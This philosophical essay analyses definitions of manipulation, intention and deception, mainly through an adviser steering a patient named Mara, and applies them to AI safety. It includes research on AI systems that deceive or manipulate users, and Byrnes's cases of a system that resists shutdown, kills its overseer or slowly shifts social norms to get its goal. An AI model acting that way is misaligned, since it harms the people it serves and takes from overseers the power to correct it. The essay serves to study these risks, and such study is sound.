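Noggle's account, which goes back to 1996, concerns the state a mediator ends up in more than the path that leads there. He holds that beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the decision. A manipulator tries to move one of these away from where he thinks it ought to be. The frightening story is therefore manipulation if the adviser expects it to make Mara more afraid of B than he thinks B warrants, even if every sentence in it is true. If he is just as frightened of B himself, he isn't manipulating her. Jason Hanna and others would judge her fear by an objective standard instead. To apply Noggle's version, we need to know what the adviser believes about B and what he was trying to make her feel.

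Pressure is a problem for this account. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes Mark, who cooks horribly and tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats her lunch. He may well mean it, and he needn't be trying to give her a false belief or a misplaced emotion.

Noggle's reply is the Mistake Account, which he defended in a 2025 book and discusses again in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026). He argues that manipulative pressure works by getting people to choose against their better judgement (akratically), and that such a choice is a mistake just as a false belief is. This explanation fits a parent who gives in to the tenth request for a new phone while still thinking it a bad idea. It fits Carola less well, because she might soberly judge that a bad lunch is better than finding out whether Mark is serious.

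### Hiding the influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation in 2019 as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and "couldn't easily become aware of". Alan Strudler had earlier suggested that manipulation works through a chain of events that succeeds only because the person doesn't know about it. So we could test for manipulation by telling the person about the chain and seeing whether it still works. The trial results may still persuade Mara when she knows her adviser hopes they will, but the frightening story might well lose its effect if she is told that he's using it to scare her. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, adopt the hidden-influence definition and report that exposing a chatbot's tactics and incentives reduced its effect on people's beliefs by 78%.

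The guilt trip is a counterexample here too, since Mara can hardly fail to notice it. Some defenders reply that the manipulator needs to hide only his intention. That helps with Iago, who pretends to be Othello's friend, but not with a teenager nagging for a phone, who hides neither the influence nor the aim. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) makes the more modest claim that covertness is a good but imperfect proxy for manipulation. This seems the better way to use the idea, because a regulator needs something to measure, and missing guilt trips is a less serious fault in a measure than in a definition.

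### Not caring whether reasons come into it

Klenk thinks all these accounts pay too little attention to how the influencer picks his method. A persuader picks one because it will help the other person see her reasons, while a manipulator picks whatever works. Klenk states this as two conditionals, and counts someone as a manipulator if either is false of him:

1. If the method had not revealed reasons to the target, the influencer would have chosen a different one.
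2. If the influencer had chosen this method, it would have revealed reasons to the target.

In one of his examples, a politician who doesn't care about the environment discovers that voters do. She gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins the election. The arguments appeal to the voters' reason and support a true conclusion. But she would have talked about anything else that won votes, so the first conditional is false of her. A diagram of her decision has no arrow from whether a speech reveals reasons to whether she gives it.

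(The second conditional is more awkward. Read literally, it makes a manipulator of someone who sincerely tries to explain the trial and does it hopelessly. Klenk also says that manipulation consists in lacking the intention to reveal reasons, and the hopeless explainer has that intention.)

Besides giving arguments, an adviser can reveal a person's reasons through a picture or a show of feeling, if it makes her more likely to recognise those reasons and act on them. An adviser could therefore tell Mara an alarming story without manipulating her, if he told it because she was underrating a real danger and would not have told it otherwise.

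The obvious objection to Klenk's account is that it counts too much as manipulation. Parents get small children into their coats by whatever means work, and lovers charm each other without thinking about reasons. Klenk accepts that this is manipulation and replies that whether it is wrong depends on the context. For instance, parents owe children more reasons as they grow up. The reply is consistent, but it means an adviser can't use the account alone to decide what to avoid. The adviser also needs to know when people are owed reasons, though a patient choosing a treatment surely is owed them.

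Perhaps counterexamples keep turning up because manipulation has no strict definition. Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that it is a cluster concept, meaning that no set of features is both necessary and sufficient, and cases resemble the clear examples to varying degrees. Researchers trying to detect manipulation by AI systems have ended up with something similar.

### Four marks of manipulation by AI systems

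In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) focus on systems that manipulate people without their designers intending it. They discuss four characteristics of manipulation and find all of them hard to define or measure.

- **Incentive.** Influencing people increases the reward that the system receives in training.
- **Intent.** The system behaves as though it were reasoning or planning about how its influence will serve an objective.
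- **Covertness.** The person doesn't know how the system is trying to change her.
- **Harm.** The influence leaves her worse off.

An incentive to manipulate is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulative behavior. A system with random settings could behave manipulatively by chance, and a trained system might never discover a manipulative tactic that would be rewarded. A definition of manipulation that left out intent would be too broad, because it would cover a system that happened on a harmful and covert tactic once while trying out actions. Covertness is hard to measure by asking people, because they may not understand the system and tend to agree when a researcher suggests that it changed them.

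Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They argue that a person who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. Mara's guilt trip again seems to be neither. Defining manipulation by its harm requires judging which changes in a person are bad. Some researchers avoid that judgement by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but this would include a program that chooses the order of maths exercises so that pupils learn more.

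Checking for an incentive requires knowing how the system was trained, while checking for covertness or harm mostly requires knowing about the person being influenced. Checking for intent requires knowing what the influencer is trying to do. Carroll and colleagues note that the existing formal definitions of intent rely on the system's utility function (how much it values each outcome) and its model of the world, neither of which is easy to find in a language model.

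### Defining what an influencer intends

Intent matters even though an adviser can't help influencing Mara. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges, that some influence is inevitable, with the case of a man on a packed subway train, on his way to a job interview. Passengers are bound to bump into each other, but that doesn't excuse him when he takes advantage of it to bump a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes.

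Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention using a causal model. The rough idea is that an agent intends to affect something if he wouldn't have acted as he did had his action made no difference to it. They describe the agent by the causal models he thinks possible, how probable he thinks each one, and the utility he attaches to every outcome. Write EU(*a*) for the expected utility of his action *a*, which is the average of the utilities weighted by his probabilities. He intends to affect a set of variables O if O is part of some set O′ for which:

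EU(*a*) ≤ the highest EU of any alternative *a*′, with O′ fixed at the values *a* would have given it

and no smaller part of O′ would do. In other words, once he is sure of getting O′ anyway, he has no further reason to prefer *a*.

Suppose Mara's adviser values her taking A at 10 and her taking B at 0, and subtracts 1 for the effort of saying anything. If he frightens her, she takes A, which is worth 9 to him. If he keeps quiet, she takes B, which is worth 0. If her choice were fixed at A whatever he did, keeping quiet would be worth 10, so he would prefer to say nothing. He therefore told the story in order to affect her choice. The same calculation shows that he intended to affect her fear.

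However, the numbers would be the same for an adviser who explains the trial honestly in order to get her onto A. He too intends to affect her choice. A different adviser might care only that she understands the evidence. He would still explain the trial if we fixed her choice at A, but not if we fixed her understanding. The definition separates this adviser from the other two, but it doesn't separate honest persuasion from manipulation when the persuader has a preferred result.

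Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that someone intended a particular result only if he thought it possible and none of the other results he thought possible had higher expected utility for him. Without this requirement, a surgeon whose patient died in a risky operation would count as having intended the death, because she did intend to affect whether the patient lived.

The answer also depends on which alternatives the modeller compares the action with. In one of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job with the same pay that would have pleased his parents. The answer also depends on which variables the model includes, such as whether it has separate variables for Mara's understanding and her fear.

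Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found a fault in this definition: it allows an agent to intend outcomes that he doesn't believe he can influence. In their version, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that another action would also cause it makes that other action just as good for him. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If leaving the garage alone would also bring him the money, he'd leave it alone. If leaving it alone would also destroy the car, he'd still want the fire. He intended to get the money but not to destroy the car. (They refine this to handle agents with several reasons and outcomes that depend on chance.)

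Ward and colleagues also give a purely behavioural version. An observer changes the agent's surroundings so that the outcome will happen whatever the agent does, then checks whether the agent behaves differently. This doesn't require access to the agent's beliefs or utilities. However, the two versions are equivalent only if the agent reliably does what is best for its goals and adapts only to gain utility. That may be a fair assumption about some trained systems, but it is a much worse one about doctors.

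### Defining deception

Francis Ward and three co-authors used the same approach to define deception, and Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition. One agent, the signaller, deceives another, the target, about a proposition if:

1. the signaller intentionally causes the target's decision;
2. the target has a false belief about the proposition; and
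3. the signaller does not believe the proposition.

Belief is also defined by behaviour here. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition was false.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It can defend or retreat. The target sees the signaller's choice and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat.

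A weak signaller that defends meets all three conditions. It scores 2 by defending, because the target leaves it alone, and would score 1 by retreating, because the target would attack. If the target's decision were fixed at "don't attack", the signaller would retreat instead and score 3, so it defends in order to prevent the attack. The target acts as if the signaller were strong and would have attacked if it had known the signaller was weak, so it falsely believes the signaller is strong. The signaller doesn't share that belief.

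To apply this definition, someone must know how both parties would have acted if they had observed something else. They don't need to know whether the signaller said anything false, which is an advantage because people can deceive with the truth. Carroll and colleagues give the example of discouraging someone from flying by telling her about real, recent plane crashes. If she wrongly concludes that her flight is dangerous, and the speaker doesn't believe it is, the definition can count this as deception. But like the simpler definition from Byrnes's commenter, it misses a frightening story that leaves Mara with only true beliefs. For this reason, Carroll and colleagues treat deception as one kind of manipulation.

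### Would other wishes have led elsewhere?

In an online discussion about AI and free will, one commenter proposed a test to identify manipulation by its results. Suppose someone asks an AI system for help buying shoes. If she would have ended up with blue ones whatever she had originally wanted, the system has probably manipulated her. A good adviser would inform her and let what she buys depend on what she wants.

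Here are invented figures for the customers of two shoe advisers, showing the share who buy blue shoes:

| | Customers who wanted blue | Customers who wanted another colour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser | 90% | 15% | 75 points |
| Second adviser | 95% | 93% | 2 points |

The first adviser changes some minds in both directions, as an honest one might. Perhaps the blue shoes pinch, or some customers look at them properly for the first time. With the second adviser, we can predict almost nothing about what a customer will buy from what she wanted. We can apply the test without knowing the adviser's mind, so it is attractive for judging systems that nobody can see inside.

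The figures compare different customers, though, and people who want blue shoes may differ in other ways, such as how easily they give in. The test concerns what a single customer would have bought if an intervention had changed her wishes and nothing else upstream.

The result of the shoe test also depends on what we hold fixed. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that scores a point whenever a user watches what it shows. Half the users prefer comedy and half prefer drama, and the system knows each user's preference. Users watch whatever they prefer, but they also watch addictive content whatever their preference. The system can therefore get the maximum score either by giving each user what she likes or by showing everyone the addictive content. Everyone watches under both policies, so if the outcome of interest is whether people watch, both fail the shoe test equally. To tell them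 apart, we have to keep the content the same and change the user's preference. A user watching a comedy would then stop if she came to prefer drama, while a user watching the addictive content would keep watching.

### A warning about poison

Even with that correction, some honest influences fail the test. Suppose a friend shouts that the bottle you are about to drink from contains poison. You put it down, and so would everyone else, whether they had wanted lemonade, water or beer. The difference between groups is zero, which is smaller than the second shoe adviser's, but the friend hasn't manipulated anyone. The same is true of a shop assistant who truthfully says that only the blue shoes are left.

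The warning does better on the test if we vary something other than your taste in drinks. Someone who wanted to kill rats would be glad to have the bottle. If it had contained lemonade, the friend would have kept quiet and you would have drunk it. So your decision depends on whether you want to avoid being poisoned and whether there is poison. It doesn't depend on which drink you like, and it shouldn't, because that has no bearing on whether to swallow poison. The test therefore works only once someone has specified which wishes are relevant. Renzo's account had the same difficulty with reasons.

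A manipulator can also pass a test that checks only whether outcomes match people's wishes. A shoe adviser might find out which colour each customer wants and then frighten her out of considering any other. Everyone who wanted blue would buy blue, and nobody else would, even though every customer was frightened when she decided.

### The controller who never acts

In 1969 Harry Frankfurt published a case that shows another way the test can go wrong. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version, Black wants Jones to kill Smith and waits to see whether Jones will poison Smith's drink. If Jones doesn't, Black will hand him a loaded gun and succeed in persuading him to shoot Smith. But Jones poisons the drink for his own reasons, and Black never does anything.

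Jones would have killed Smith whatever he had wanted at first, so he fails the shoe test. But nobody influenced him, and his wishes led to his action as directly as anyone's do.

In the causal model, Smith dies if Jones poisons or shoots him, Jones shoots if Black persuades him, and Black persuades him exactly when Jones doesn't use the poison. If we intervene so that Jones doesn't use the poison, Black steps in and Smith dies anyway. But under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of an actual cause, we can hold other variables at their actual values. Black didn't persuade Jones, and if we hold that fixed and remove the poison, Smith lives, so Jones's poisoning caused the death.

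Suppose Mara reads about both treatments and picks A, while an adviser waits in the corridor, ready to frighten her if she leans towards B. Because he could step in, she would have ended up on A whatever she wanted. But he stayed silent, and if we hold that silence fixed, she would have taken B if she had wanted it. Her choice therefore came from her own deliberation. He still deserves criticism for being prepared to override her, but the fault is in his policy, not in how she decided.

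### Combining path, aim and sensitivity

A usable test has to consider how the influence actually worked, the influencer's aim, and whether the choice was sensitive to the values that mattered. For Mara, we would start with what the adviser did, keeping any idle controllers inactive. We would then keep his words fixed and vary what she cares about in a treatment, such as its side effects or her chances of recovery, to see whether her choice changes through her own understanding of the options. We would also find out whether he would have chosen another method if this one had not helped her see her reasons.

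The honest explanation passes all three tests, even if the adviser hopes she'll choose A. The frightening story fails if it would have kept her on A however much she minded the side effects, and if the adviser picked it only because it would work. The poison warning passes once the relevant value is safety. The shoe adviser who frightens people into choosing their own favourite colour fails because of how they came to choose it. Klenk's politician fails only because of her aim, and it is debatable how much that wrongs the voters, since they heard good arguments and were free to reject them.

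Each part requires different knowledge. An observer might establish the path from a record of the conversation and some understanding of how people react to fear. To establish the aim, he needs either the influencer's beliefs and utilities or enough experiments on its behaviour to substitute for them. He cannot learn from either which of Mara's values the decision should follow. If he picks the wrong ones, a poison warning looks like manipulation. He can also mistake a frightening story for advice if he leaves out the side effects she dreads.

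## Choosing a form of preference that can express respect for choice

To respect a person's choice, an adviser who can tell an honest explanation from a frightening story must also prefer the explanation, even when the story would work just as well. Whether a utility function can express this preference depends on what it assigns values to.

Write *h* for a history, meaning everything that happens from the adviser's action to Mara's recovery, and end(*h*) for the state in which it finishes. Write *h*_A and *h*_B for the histories that would have occurred if Mara had wanted A or B, with the background factors and the adviser's policy unchanged. The utility function could then take one of three forms:

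- An end-state utility, u(end(*h*)), depends only on how things finish.
- A history utility, U(*h*), can depend on anything that happens along the way.
- A counterfactual utility, V(*h*, *h*_A, *h*_B), can also depend on what would have happened if Mara had wanted something else.

Each form can express everything the simpler ones can, because a function of the whole history can depend on the ending alone. The simplest form would be the easiest to work with, but it can't express respect for choice.

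### Two histories with the same ending

Here are two of Mara's histories:

*h*₁: honest explanation → she understands the trial → she chooses A → she recovers

*h*₂: frightening story → she fears B → she chooses A → she recovers

Suppose by the end her fear has passed and nobody remembers the conversation. Then end(*h*₁) = end(*h*₂), so u(end(*h*₁)) = u(end(*h*₂)) for any function u. An adviser with an end-state utility is therefore indifferent between explaining and frightening, and any small advantage will determine which he does. If the explanation takes an hour, the frightening story takes a minute, and he wants to finish his paperwork by the evening, he'll tell the story.

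One could reply that the end state should include a record of how he treated her, such as a note in her file. An end-state utility could then give a low number to any state with a bad record in it. But an adviser who cares about the record has a reason to falsify it, or to prefer kinds of manipulation that leave no trace. (If the laws of physics are reversible, a complete description of the final state would fix the whole past, and no falsification would be possible. A utility function defined on such descriptions would really be a history utility, in a form nobody could use.)

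The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen would say that the two histories have the same culmination outcome, which is what one is left with at the end, but different comprehensive outcomes, which include the process that led there. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), he argued that preferences may reasonably depend on the process of choice, including who does the choosing. In his example, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host steered him to the most comfortable chair, but he won't rush to take it himself. Either way he would sit in the same chair, so the culmination outcome is the same. The guest isn't being irrational, and he is still maximising something, though not comfort alone.

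Steven Byrnes drew a similar contrast for AI systems in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), before he came to doubt that manipulation has a useful definition. He was looking for a preference that would make a system corrigible, meaning that people can switch it off or change its goals without the system resisting. He compared a preference for humans to remain in control with a preference for humans to ultimately end up in control. A system with the second preference could take control away from everyone now and hand it back much later. Only the first preference rules this out, and it can't be expressed as a ranking of states at some distant time. Similarly, an adviser who wants Mara to be in charge of her treatment by Friday could keep her sedated until Thursday night.

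Byrnes also describes what might go wrong with a system that wants whatever future its overseer would want. It might resist being switched off, kill the overseer, take his brain apart to find out exactly what he preferred, and then bring about the future he wanted, except that he would not be in it.

### Getting one's way by luck

A history utility can penalise manipulation directly, for example by scoring Mara's recovery and subtracting something for each instance of manipulation. However, it may not penalise the adviser from the previous section, who waits in the corridor but never has to step in because Mara happens to want A. The same events would have occurred if he had gone home, so every history utility gives the two cases the same score unless the history includes his plans.

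A counterfactual utility can distinguish them. If Mara had wanted B, she would have taken it if he had gone home, but she would have ended up on A with him in the corridor. She still chose A herself, but she was less free than she seemed.

Economists' standard theory of the consumer has the same limitation. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, points out that it values a set of affordable options only by the one the consumer picks. If all the others disappeared, leaving her no choice, the theory would imply that she was exactly as well off as before.

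Isaiah Berlin pictured a person's options as doors and thought that freedom depends on how many are open, including the ones she never tries. The argument for this, as the philosopher Philip Pettit sets it out, is that if freedom required only that the door you want is open, a prisoner could make himself free by coming to like prison, which is absurd. In *Capability and Freedom*, Pettit (2001) concludes that a person is free to choose between A and B only if her preference is decisive whatever its content, so that she would get A if she preferred A and B if she preferred B.

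The argument matters even more when an adviser can change the preference, as the content recommenders described earlier can.

Pettit takes the reasoning one step further. Suppose that every door is open, but only because a doorkeeper happens to like you. If that were enough for freedom, someone with a hostile doorkeeper could free herself by flattering him, or by learning not to mind flattering him. Pettit finds this as absurd as the contented prisoner, so he wants a person's preference to be decisive regardless of other people's favour as well. (He allows that such independence comes in degrees.)

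This is a problem for anyone hoping to protect Mara by giving her adviser the right preferences, because she would still depend on his goodwill. If he would let her choose B today but might not tomorrow, she isn't free in Pettit's sense, however well he treats her. An adviser who cared about this kind of freedom would have to do more than avoid interfering. He might give her a copy of her records and the number of another clinic, so that she could do without him.

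### Choosing and getting what one would have chosen

The counterfactual test doesn't require Mara to do the choosing. Pettit reports an example that Sen used in 1983 to argue that it shouldn't. Doctors respect an unconscious patient's wish not to have a certain treatment, even though they think doing so lowers her chances of recovery. She exercises no control, but Sen thinks her liberty is well served. "To see liberty exclusively in terms of who is exercising control is inadequate", he wrote. He called this kind of liberty indirect liberty.

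Pettit agrees, but adds that the doctors must withhold the treatment because she doesn't want it. If they withheld it because they had run out of the drug, she would get what she wanted by luck. The counterfactual test handles this case correctly, since she would have gone without the drug even if she had wanted it. The doctors can otherwise have various motives. They may be following her written instructions, or guessing at her wishes and worrying that she will dismiss them if they guess wrong.

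Still, the test can't distinguish between Mara choosing A and an adviser ordering for her whatever she would have chosen. People seem to value deciding for its own sake when they pay to make a decision themselves. Anyone who shares that view has to add the act of deciding back as a feature of the history, as Sen does with his point about who does the choosing.

A more serious difficulty is deciding at what point to suppose that Mara's wishes were different. An adviser might brainwash her into wanting A and then do whatever she asks. The following table shows which treatment Mara would receive if we intervened to make her want B, either before the adviser acted or at the moment of choice.

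| Adviser | Wants B before he acts | Wants B as she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the trial honestly | A or B, depending on the evidence | B |
| Brainwashes her, then obeys her | A | B |
| Waits in the corridor | A | A |

If we change her wish at the moment of choice, the brainwasher does as well as the honest adviser. If we change it before he acts, the test catches the brainwasher, but it may also condemn an honest explanation that would have changed her mind. A counterfactual utility that looks only at which treatment she would have received therefore isn't enough at either point. The better plan seems to be to use the later test to check that her wishes decide what happens, and to use the actual history to check how she came by them. We could write this as

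V = R(*h*) − λM(*h*) − μD

where R scores her recovery, M counts the manipulations that occur, and D counts the relevant wishes that would have been overridden at the moment of choice. The numbers λ and μ say how much each of these matters compared with recovery. The brainwasher loses points through M and the man in the corridor through D.

Respecting several people's choices at once raises a further problem, which Sen described in 1970 as the "Liberal Paradox". In his example, a prude and a libertine have one copy of a racy novel. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine read it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man has the final say over his own reading, "nobody reads it" ranks above "the prude reads it", and "the libertine reads it" ranks above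 "nobody reads it". But both men prefer the prude reading it to the libertine reading it, so the rankings form a circle and no option is best. Sen proved that no general rule can give at least two people a decisive say over something personal, always follow unanimous preferences, and still produce a consistent ranking whatever people want. An agent that respects everyone's choices must therefore sometimes leave everyone with an outcome they like less than another available one.

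### A utility function for any behaviour

Moving from end states to histories creates a problem, because a utility function over histories can justify any behavior. Byrnes introduces this problem with an example that Eliezer Yudkowsky used in 2017 to show how inconsistent preferences waste money. A restaurant customer pays a cent to swap his onion pizza for a pineapple one, another cent to swap that for a mushroom one, and another to go back to pineapple, then keeps paying to switch between the two. If he cares about which pizza he ends up with, he is wasting his money. But he may not care about the pizza. If he enjoys making the waiter run to and from the kitchen, he is paying for something he wants.

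Rohin Shah generalised this in 2018. Take any policy π, however strange, and define a utility function on histories as follows:

U_π(*h*) = 1 if every action the agent takes in *h* is the one that π prescribes, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π gets the maximum U_π of 1, so π is optimal. For example, π could be the policy of frightening every patient whose surname begins with a vowel and explaining the trial to everyone else. An adviser who does this maximises U_π. So if we know only that someone maximises some utility on histories, we can infer nothing about what he will do. The same is true of counterfactual utilities, which include history utilities as special cases.

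That would be a strong objection to the claim that an agent will respect people's choices because it has preferences about histories. It is a weaker objection to using such preferences to describe respect, since they can express respect even though they can also express nonsense. But we have to restrict the function to specify what respect involves.

One restriction is that the utility may depend only on a short list of features of the history, chosen beforehand. If those features are how well the patient recovers and how many manipulations occur, surnames can't matter. Another restriction is that the features must trade off at the same rate in every case. Suppose the adviser refuses to frighten Mara although this would raise her chance of recovery by 10 percentage points, then frightens another patient for a gain of 5 points. No utility of the form R − λM fits both decisions, because the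 first requires λ to be at least 10 and the second requires it to be at most 5. Under these restrictions, an observer can show that the adviser's choices are inconsistent, as they can with the pizza customer who really does care about pizza.

A preference for simple functions would help too. U_π contains the whole policy, so it is at least as complicated as the behaviour it is supposed to explain, whereas "fewer manipulations" is short. But it is short only because it leaves "manipulation" undefined, and the previous section showed how hard that word is to define. Byrnes hoped that an AI system could learn a concept such as "the humans remain in control" from books and videos, as people do, and use it without a definition. He called what happens in strange situations, where the concept breaks down, an important, hard and open question. One commenter told him to write the function down in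 mathematics and try it in a toy environment. This seems fair, because someone who can't say which histories count as humans remaining in control can't say which behaviour the preference rules out.

### Manipulating one person to prevent five manipulations

Even after settling what counts as manipulation, we have to decide whether the adviser should avoid manipulating people himself or try to reduce the amount of manipulation in the world. Suppose his clinic is about to send five patients a leaflet designed to frighten them off treatment B. The clinic will withdraw the leaflet only if a patient complains today, and Mara is the only patient he can reach. She has no interest in complaining, but he could frighten her into it.

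If the adviser's goal is to minimise manipulation, he should frighten Mara, since one manipulation is fewer than five. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defended a different structure, the side constraint. A side constraint rules out certain actions before the agent asks which of the rest is best, rather than giving the agent something to promote. An adviser with a side constraint against manipulation would not frighten Mara, even though the leaflet would then go out.

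Nozick saw that this might look irrational, since manipulating Mara would mean less manipulation overall. He answered that people are ends and not merely means, and that frightening Mara would use her for the benefit of others. But the clinic is using the other five, so concern for people as ends might seem to favour stopping it. Frances Kamm replies to this sort of objection by appealing to status. If it were permissible to manipulate Mara to protect the five, all six would lack the status of people whom others may not manipulate for a good cause. The five would suffer less manipulation but would lose that status. I suppose the two sides simply differ on whether such status is worth having when it does so little for the people who have it.

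Sen also objects to Nozick that a pure constraint against interference gives nobody a reason to defend people from interference by others. If the adviser could stop the leaflet with one honest phone call, the constraint wouldn't require him to make it. Sen calls this an "internal tension" in the view and proposes counting violations as bad when evaluating what to do. He adds that one person's deliberate violation of another's freedom may deserve special weight, beyond the loss of freedom it causes.

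One way to use that idea is to let each agent give extra weight to his own violations. Suppose the adviser counts a manipulation of his own as 8 and anyone else's as 1. He makes the phone call, because it prevents five violations without his manipulating anyone. He won't frighten Mara to prevent five manipulations by others (8 against 5), but he would do it to prevent ten. If he counts only his own manipulations, he never frightens her to stop somebody else, but he also loses his reason to make the call.

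Philosophers call such a ranking agent-relative, because the adviser and the clinic's director would rank the same events differently. It imitates a side constraint quite well, but the two differ if the later manipulations would be the adviser's own. Suppose he knows that he'll give in to pressure tomorrow and frighten five patients unless he frightens Mara today. The ranking would favor frightening Mara, which a side constraint would forbid.

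| What the adviser follows | Five by the clinic | Five by himself tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| A side constraint | Leaves Mara alone | Leaves Mara alone |
| Fewest manipulations by anyone | Frightens her | Frightens her |
| Fewest manipulations by him | Leaves her alone | Frightens her |
| Fewest manipulations by him now | Leaves her alone | Leaves her alone |

To match the constraint in both cases, the ranking has to be relative to the present moment as well as to the agent. But an AI system that cares only about whether it is manipulating people now has no reason to avoid becoming a manipulator later, or building a successor that manipulates people. Byrnes avoids this by having the system score whole plans. A plan that includes building an uncontrollable successor scores badly on "the humans will remain in control", so the system rejects it. But scoring whole plans again gives the system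 a reason to do a little harm now to prevent more harm later. It seems hard to design a system that cares about its future conduct but never behaves worse now to improve it.

### Recasting duties as rankings

The table suggests that one can always find a ranking to match a duty, given enough freedom to adjust it. James Dreier argued in 1993 that practically any moral theory can be expressed as a ranking of outcomes, as long as the ranking may vary from agent to agent. Roughly, outcomes in which a person does what the theory forbids him to do rank below those in which he doesn't. Douglas Portmore, who has defended this project at length, thinks it keeps the appeal of consequentialism (the view that the rightness of acts depends on how good their outcomes are) without its unwelcome verdicts. On his view, it can hardly be wrong to bring about the outcome one has most reason to prefer.

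The recipe resembles Shah's construction because both start with the verdicts and derive the ranking from them. Campbell Brown replied in 2011 that consequentialism has more content than this and that some theories can't be recast as consequentialist. One of his requirements is that everyone share the same ranking, and a side constraint violates this requirement. A1 and A5 denote the adviser manipulating one person and five people, and C1 and C5 denote the clinic doing the same.

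1. The adviser must not manipulate one person to stop the clinic manipulating five, so C5 ranks above A1.
2. The clinic must not manipulate one person to stop the adviser manipulating five, so A5 ranks above C1.
3. Fewer manipulations by the same party are better, so A1 ranks above A5, and C1 above C5.

Together these give C1 above C5, C5 above A1, A1 above A5, and A5 above C1, which is circular. So no shared ranking can lead both the adviser and the clinic to respect the constraint.

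An engineer building one system may not mind, because she needs only a function for that system to maximise. But Brown also requires that some option always be permissible, and that requirement does apply to her. Some moral theories allow for dilemmas in which everything a person could do is wrong. For example, anything the adviser tells Mara might play on one of her fears, and so might saying nothing. A ranking of finitely many options always has at least one option at the top, so it can't represent him as wronging her whatever he does. This doesn't matter for deciding what to do, since he has to do something. But he may owe her an apology afterwards, and a ranking that only picks out the best option doesn't show that.

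Philosophers also disagree about whether two theories with the same verdicts are the same theory. Under the side constraint, the adviser owes it to Mara not to frighten her. The agent-relative ranking instead requires him to prefer a world in which he doesn't frighten her, which makes him sound mainly concerned with avoiding wrongdoing himself. Mara might reasonably care which of these concerns motivates him.

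### A strict rule or a weight

The remaining choice is how much the preference should count against a good outcome. A strict rule forbids manipulation whatever the benefit, while a weight allows it if the benefit is large enough. If the adviser treats manipulating Mara as equivalent to a 20-point drop in her chance of recovery, he would frighten her to raise that chance by 25 percentage points, but not by 15.

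Strict rules deal badly with uncertainty. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this objection to absolute moral prohibitions in 2006. The adviser can never be sure that a remark won't prey on Mara's fears. If he must minimize the probability of manipulation before he considers anything else, he'll prefer a remark with a 0.1% risk to a much more useful one with a 0.2% risk, and in practice her recovery will never influence what he says. If he instead allows himself any conversation with a risk below 5%, he could have twenty separate conversations with a 4% risk each, and the chance that he manipulates someone would be 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%. The rule permits all twenty, though it would forbid a single act with a 56% risk. Giving manipulation a weight avoids both results, because each risk then counts against a remark in proportion to its probability.

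This approach requires the adviser to decide how many points a manipulation counts against an option, and he may not know. This kind of uncertainty is Sen's second reason why the act of choosing matters, since people often have to choose before they have finished judging. He thinks they can still maximise, in the sense of picking an option when there is no other they prefer. If the adviser is sure only that a manipulation counts for somewhere between 10 and 40 points, he should refuse to frighten Mara for a gain of 5 and might do it for a gain of 50. For gains between 10 and 40, his preferences don't determine what he should do. Given what is at stake for Mara, it would be sensible for him to refuse in those cases too.

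In 2021, Byrnes proposed a system that weighs human control alongside its other goals. His example was a system with the goal of making paperclips, a standard stand-in for any goal unrelated to human welfare. The system scores each possible plan on how well it fits "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control". It then combines the scores, perhaps by a weighted average, and picks a plan that does well on both. He argued that a system can pursue outcomes without pursuing them exclusively, since people care about other things too and have still managed to invent rocket engines. He accepted that such a system would make fewer paperclips than one with no other goal.

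If the two scores are simply added and the paperclip score has no upper limit, enough paperclips will outweigh any fixed penalty for taking control away from people. Capping the paperclip score would help. So would multiplying the two scores, since a plan that left humans with no control would then get zero however many paperclips it produced. The method of combining the scores may therefore need to be "something more complicated", as Byrnes put it.

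By 2026 he had become more worried about a problem that better arithmetic wouldn't fix. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* describes a system with two motives loosely modelled on human ones. One resembles sympathy and makes the system want people to feel more pleasure and less displeasure. On its own, this motive might lead it to strap everyone to tables with heroin drips. The other resembles pride in following social norms and respecting other people's preferences, and is supposed to prevent that. He fears that the desire for the outcome will eventually "win", because the norms can change. The system might move society towards the drips, even without intending to, so gradually that it never breaks a norm in force at the time. He isn't sure of this and says it might turn out to be fine.

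The same thing could happen on a smaller scale at Mara's clinic. Suppose the adviser subtracts points for anything that the staff would currently call manipulation. This year he makes his account of B slightly more alarming than usual, and more patients recover. His colleagues get used to it and copy him. The next year, an account slightly more alarming than that seems normal, and after ten years everyone regards the frightening story as good counselling. He never loses points, because the staff don't consider any of the changes manipulation when he makes them. For the same reason, raising the penalty from 20 points to 2,000 or adopting a strict rule would make no difference.

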